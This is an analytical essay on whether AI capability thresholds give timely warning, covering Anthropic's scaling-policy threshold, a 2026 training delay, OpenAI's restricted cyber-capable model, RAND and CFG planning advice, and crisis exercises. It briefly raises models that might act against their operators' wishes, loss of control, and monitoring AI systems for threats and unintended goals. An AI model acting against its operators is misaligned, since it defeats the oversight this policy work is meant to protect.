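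The delay is hard to avoid, because a test score measures a finished model, and the research behind that model took place months before. A company can get earlier notice by acting on what it expects instead of waiting for results. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, allows this. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company can meet it in two ways:

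- A model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- The company observes or expects twice the normal pace of progress, meaning two years' worth in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

On 9 November Anthropic wrote in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. The next day it stated in another amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the first judgement is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

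Expectations are harder for outsiders to check than results. Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public assessment. The filing also didn't specify which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Earlier warnings depend more on forecasts, which only the company can see unless inspectors have access to them.

A few months' notice may be enough for a company to change its training schedule, but not for a parliament to pass a law.

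### Whether institutions act on the signal

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, proposed if-then commitments as a way to make a response more reliable. A developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company will make sure that customers can't get this help and that thieves can't steal the model.

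Mengesha and colleagues say the advantage of the commitment is that it fixes who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. The sisters' trigger for reopening talks with the landlord works the same way, but they can cancel it whenever they like because nobody else is a party to it.

RAND advises against treating AI indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and made obsolete tests that were supposed to last for years, but no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy. According to RAND, this is because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

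This history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems. Most governments had not promised to do anything when an AI system passed a bar exam, so they broke no commitment by doing nothing. One could equally conclude that milestones get ignored unless someone has agreed on a response beforehand.

RAND wants triggers for reassessing plans. For example, officials should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress once an AI system can complete several-week software projects on its own. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the review has a deadline and ends in a decision.

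RAND also recommends different signals for different policies.

| Policy area | What to respond to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities, before release | A dangerous model is a risk as soon as it exists |
| Jobs and training | Observed job losses, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these effects and adjust gradually |
| Research and infrastructure | No signal, since support should be continuous | Projects take years, and stopping and restarting is expensive |

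The division is based on how much harm a late response could do. A model that can help design a pathogen could do irreversible harm before it goes on sale, so RAND wants security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. It also wants officials to consider whether a capability gives attackers an advantage over defenders, who may gain as much from it. Labour policy can more often wait for evidence, if the support programmes already exist.

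### What happened to two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's policy once included a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange between a critic, Nathan Calvin, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included the loss of the unilateral commitment. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures, including strict filtering of biological information and a delay to an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly for the company.

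Anthropic also changed some of the thresholds themselves. The contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can make a vague threshold more precise, but when a company revises a threshold it is approaching, outsiders need to see both versions to know whether the new one is easier or harder to cross.

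The public record of what followed comes mainly from Zinner, from *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and from *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration late |
| 2 November | It adds that it may "imminently meet" the threshold for AI research |
| 10 November | It states that it has met the threshold, based on expectations |
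| 19 November | It sells shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model |

Readers first learned about the threshold from documents written for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A news digest, Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), repeats TechCrunch's caution that a prospectus is both disclosure and marketing. A company about to sell shares may benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough. It also faces legal consequences if it misleads investors, which may be why the prospectus included the information. On the day of the sale, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

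The policy says that at this threshold Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats from both staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have the goals it intended. The plans do not include stopping. The policy lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

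The measures of 30 November went further. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur writes that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

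It is unclear how much of this the threshold caused. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had acted to meet a higher standard. He had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), two months before the filing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic acted within three weeks of declaring the threshold met, but it chose the delay after that declaration. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle the response before the signal arrives, when the company doesn't yet know what it would have to give up.

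Anthropic did better with a smaller promise. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that would find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but the goal had a deadline and a test. It also required a modest sacrifice, while keeping the promise to pause could have meant losing its position in the market.

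On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

This was a real response, since most customers received a weaker version than OpenAI could have sold them. It also shows that a model can cross even the highest threshold and still be sold. And when a company restricts what customers can use, it still holds the unrestricted model, which may be just as dangerous if someone steals it or if it acts against its operators' wishes.

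### What would make a response more reliable

Mengesha and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint tends to fail under commercial pressure. Anthropic's abandoned promise fits that view, although the company's later delay is some evidence against it.

The usual reply is that thresholds should be legally binding, and Amodei agrees. According to Diario TI's summary, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, and regulators to block the training or use of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose any threshold values, and choosing them is the hardest part of the work.

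A company's voluntary rule can be much weaker than the law its leader wants. Dario Amodei suggests that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If a company produced a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15%, and a 60-day wait by at most two-thirds. The actual delays would be shorter because staff could keep using the previous model. Anthropic may have good reasons to start with a short trial, and a company that waited 60 days alone would also give its rivals a larger lead than one that waited 14.

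Legal thresholds need a government that can enforce them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that new laws in California and New York require companies to report serious incidents, but depend on someone being able to act on the reports. In their pilot study, all but one of the 13 government capabilities they rated needed preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a state that had prepared ten of those might still fail.

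Institutions can therefore act on a signal, but their record so far gives little reason to assume they will, especially when they can quietly withdraw a promise that has become burdensome.

### Whether the future is outside the planner's control

The sisters cannot make the insurer stay, so they can reasonably treat its departure as an outside event. An AI company's own decisions, however, help determine how fast AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

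If he is right, a scenario such as Take-Off partly describes what companies and governments might choose. A company that only prepares for Take-Off, as it would for an earthquake, overlooks that it could choose not to cause it.

Competition makes this harder to see. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Each company sees its rivals' progress as an outside force. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing towards superintelligence encourages others to race, even if the company also encourages them to copy its safety practices. No single company controls the pace, but it results from what they all do, and an agreement or a law could change it.

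Forecasts and scenarios can also influence what they describe. RAND cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a shared plan, and companies invested to keep up because they expected everyone else to. Optimistic AI forecasts may attract money and staff in the same way, while pessimistic ones may make governments complacent. A published scenario in which one country wins an AI race could lead another to start racing. Authors can't prevent this entirely, but they can include scenarios in which countries cooperate, so that readers don't assume a race is inevitable.

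How much the premise fails depends on the planner. A small country can take the pace of AI research as given. The American government, which can regulate the leading companies, should treat that pace as partly its own decision, and so should the companies themselves.

### Measures that work without a warning

If warnings come late and institutions may not respond, a government can look for policies that it won't need to change. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes 20 such policies for Europe and claims that each performs well in all five of the think tank's scenarios.

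CFG began with more than 40 policies. Evaluators rated each one for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and stated how confident they were in recommending it. They also picked their ten favourites. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario, CFG marked the policy as potentially controversial.

CFG rates six of the 20 proposals as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The case for hiring them is convincing because a government needs people who understand AI whether progress stalls or accelerates. The case for a unified European capital market depends more on the scenario. CFG calls it critical if a few companies dominate or if China and the United States compete, but less urgent if progress reaches a plateau. It also gives this proposal its lowest rating for political feasibility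 and its highest for difficulty.

Half of the policies are not specific to AI. This helps make them robust, since a better capital market would be worth having even if AI fell short of expectations. But it also means that the scenarios may have had little effect on which policies were chosen. A policy that does well in every scenario isn't guaranteed to have low regret, since a better option may be missing from the list.

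CFG warns against choosing only some of its 20 proposals, because they depend on one another. The proposed European AI laboratory, for example, needs the computing power that another proposal would supply. The package is robust to different AI futures, but it works only if the EU and its member states adopt most of it, which ordinary politics could prevent.

### Planning by capability

CFG preferred measures that are useful across many scenarios to those that matter in only one, so its list may leave out a power that a government would need only in the worst case. Mengesha and colleagues look for both kinds of measure. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and civil emergency work, where planners ask what a government must be able to do rather than which threat is most likely.

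They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model or mobilising an institution. They then test capabilities against four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyber attacks. The design calls for eight scenarios of each kind, which would make 32, but the full matrix they describe has 28.

For each scenario, raters answer yes or no to three questions: whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without the capability. They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same ratings.

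| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | Helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Helps, and costs only the state's own money and effort |
| No substitute | Helps, and nothing else can replace it |
| Worst case | Meets the "no substitute" rule in a crisis that threatens humanity's survival |

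Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with international action and the mobilisation of institutions near the top. If that held up in a larger study, governments could start preparing before agreeing on how cautious to be.

However, the agreement is partly a result of how the rules work. Four of the five rules count any capability that helps at least moderately, so they tend to favour the same ones. The "decisive only" rule sets a higher standard and produced a different ranking. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system met it in 32%, more than any other capability. A government that wants capabilities that help in many scenarios would therefore prepare differently from one that wants to end a crisis.

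The team describes the numbers in its ranking as illustrative. The ranking covers only the 13 of 65 capabilities the team managed to rate, and only seven scenarios were severe enough for the "worst case" rule. The method identifies what a government should have ready but not when to pay for it. Indicators could help with that decision, so the two methods complement each other.

Two of the team's suggestions require few resources and hardly depend on the ratings. A government can decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether it has working contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators. Governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.

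### Rehearsing the decision

RAND's Day After AGI exercises try to find out how people will behave when the signal arrives, which a table of ratings doesn't show. Participants advise the American president in an invented crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

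Participants drew opposite recommendations from the same signals. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China's back, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on how much time they believed they had.

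Better measurement would have settled only some of the participants' disagreement. They wanted the government to be able to check the company's claim quickly, and a trigger would be more useful if it specified who does the checking. But they also disagreed about which danger was worse, which no indicator could resolve.

These were exercises, and real officials might be more careful or more frightened. But exercises can expose missing preparations with little at stake. Participants who expected a decisive first-mover advantage recommended actions that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. A government that learns this from an exercise can design a faster procedure, with its own safeguards, before anyone has a reason to skip the existing one.
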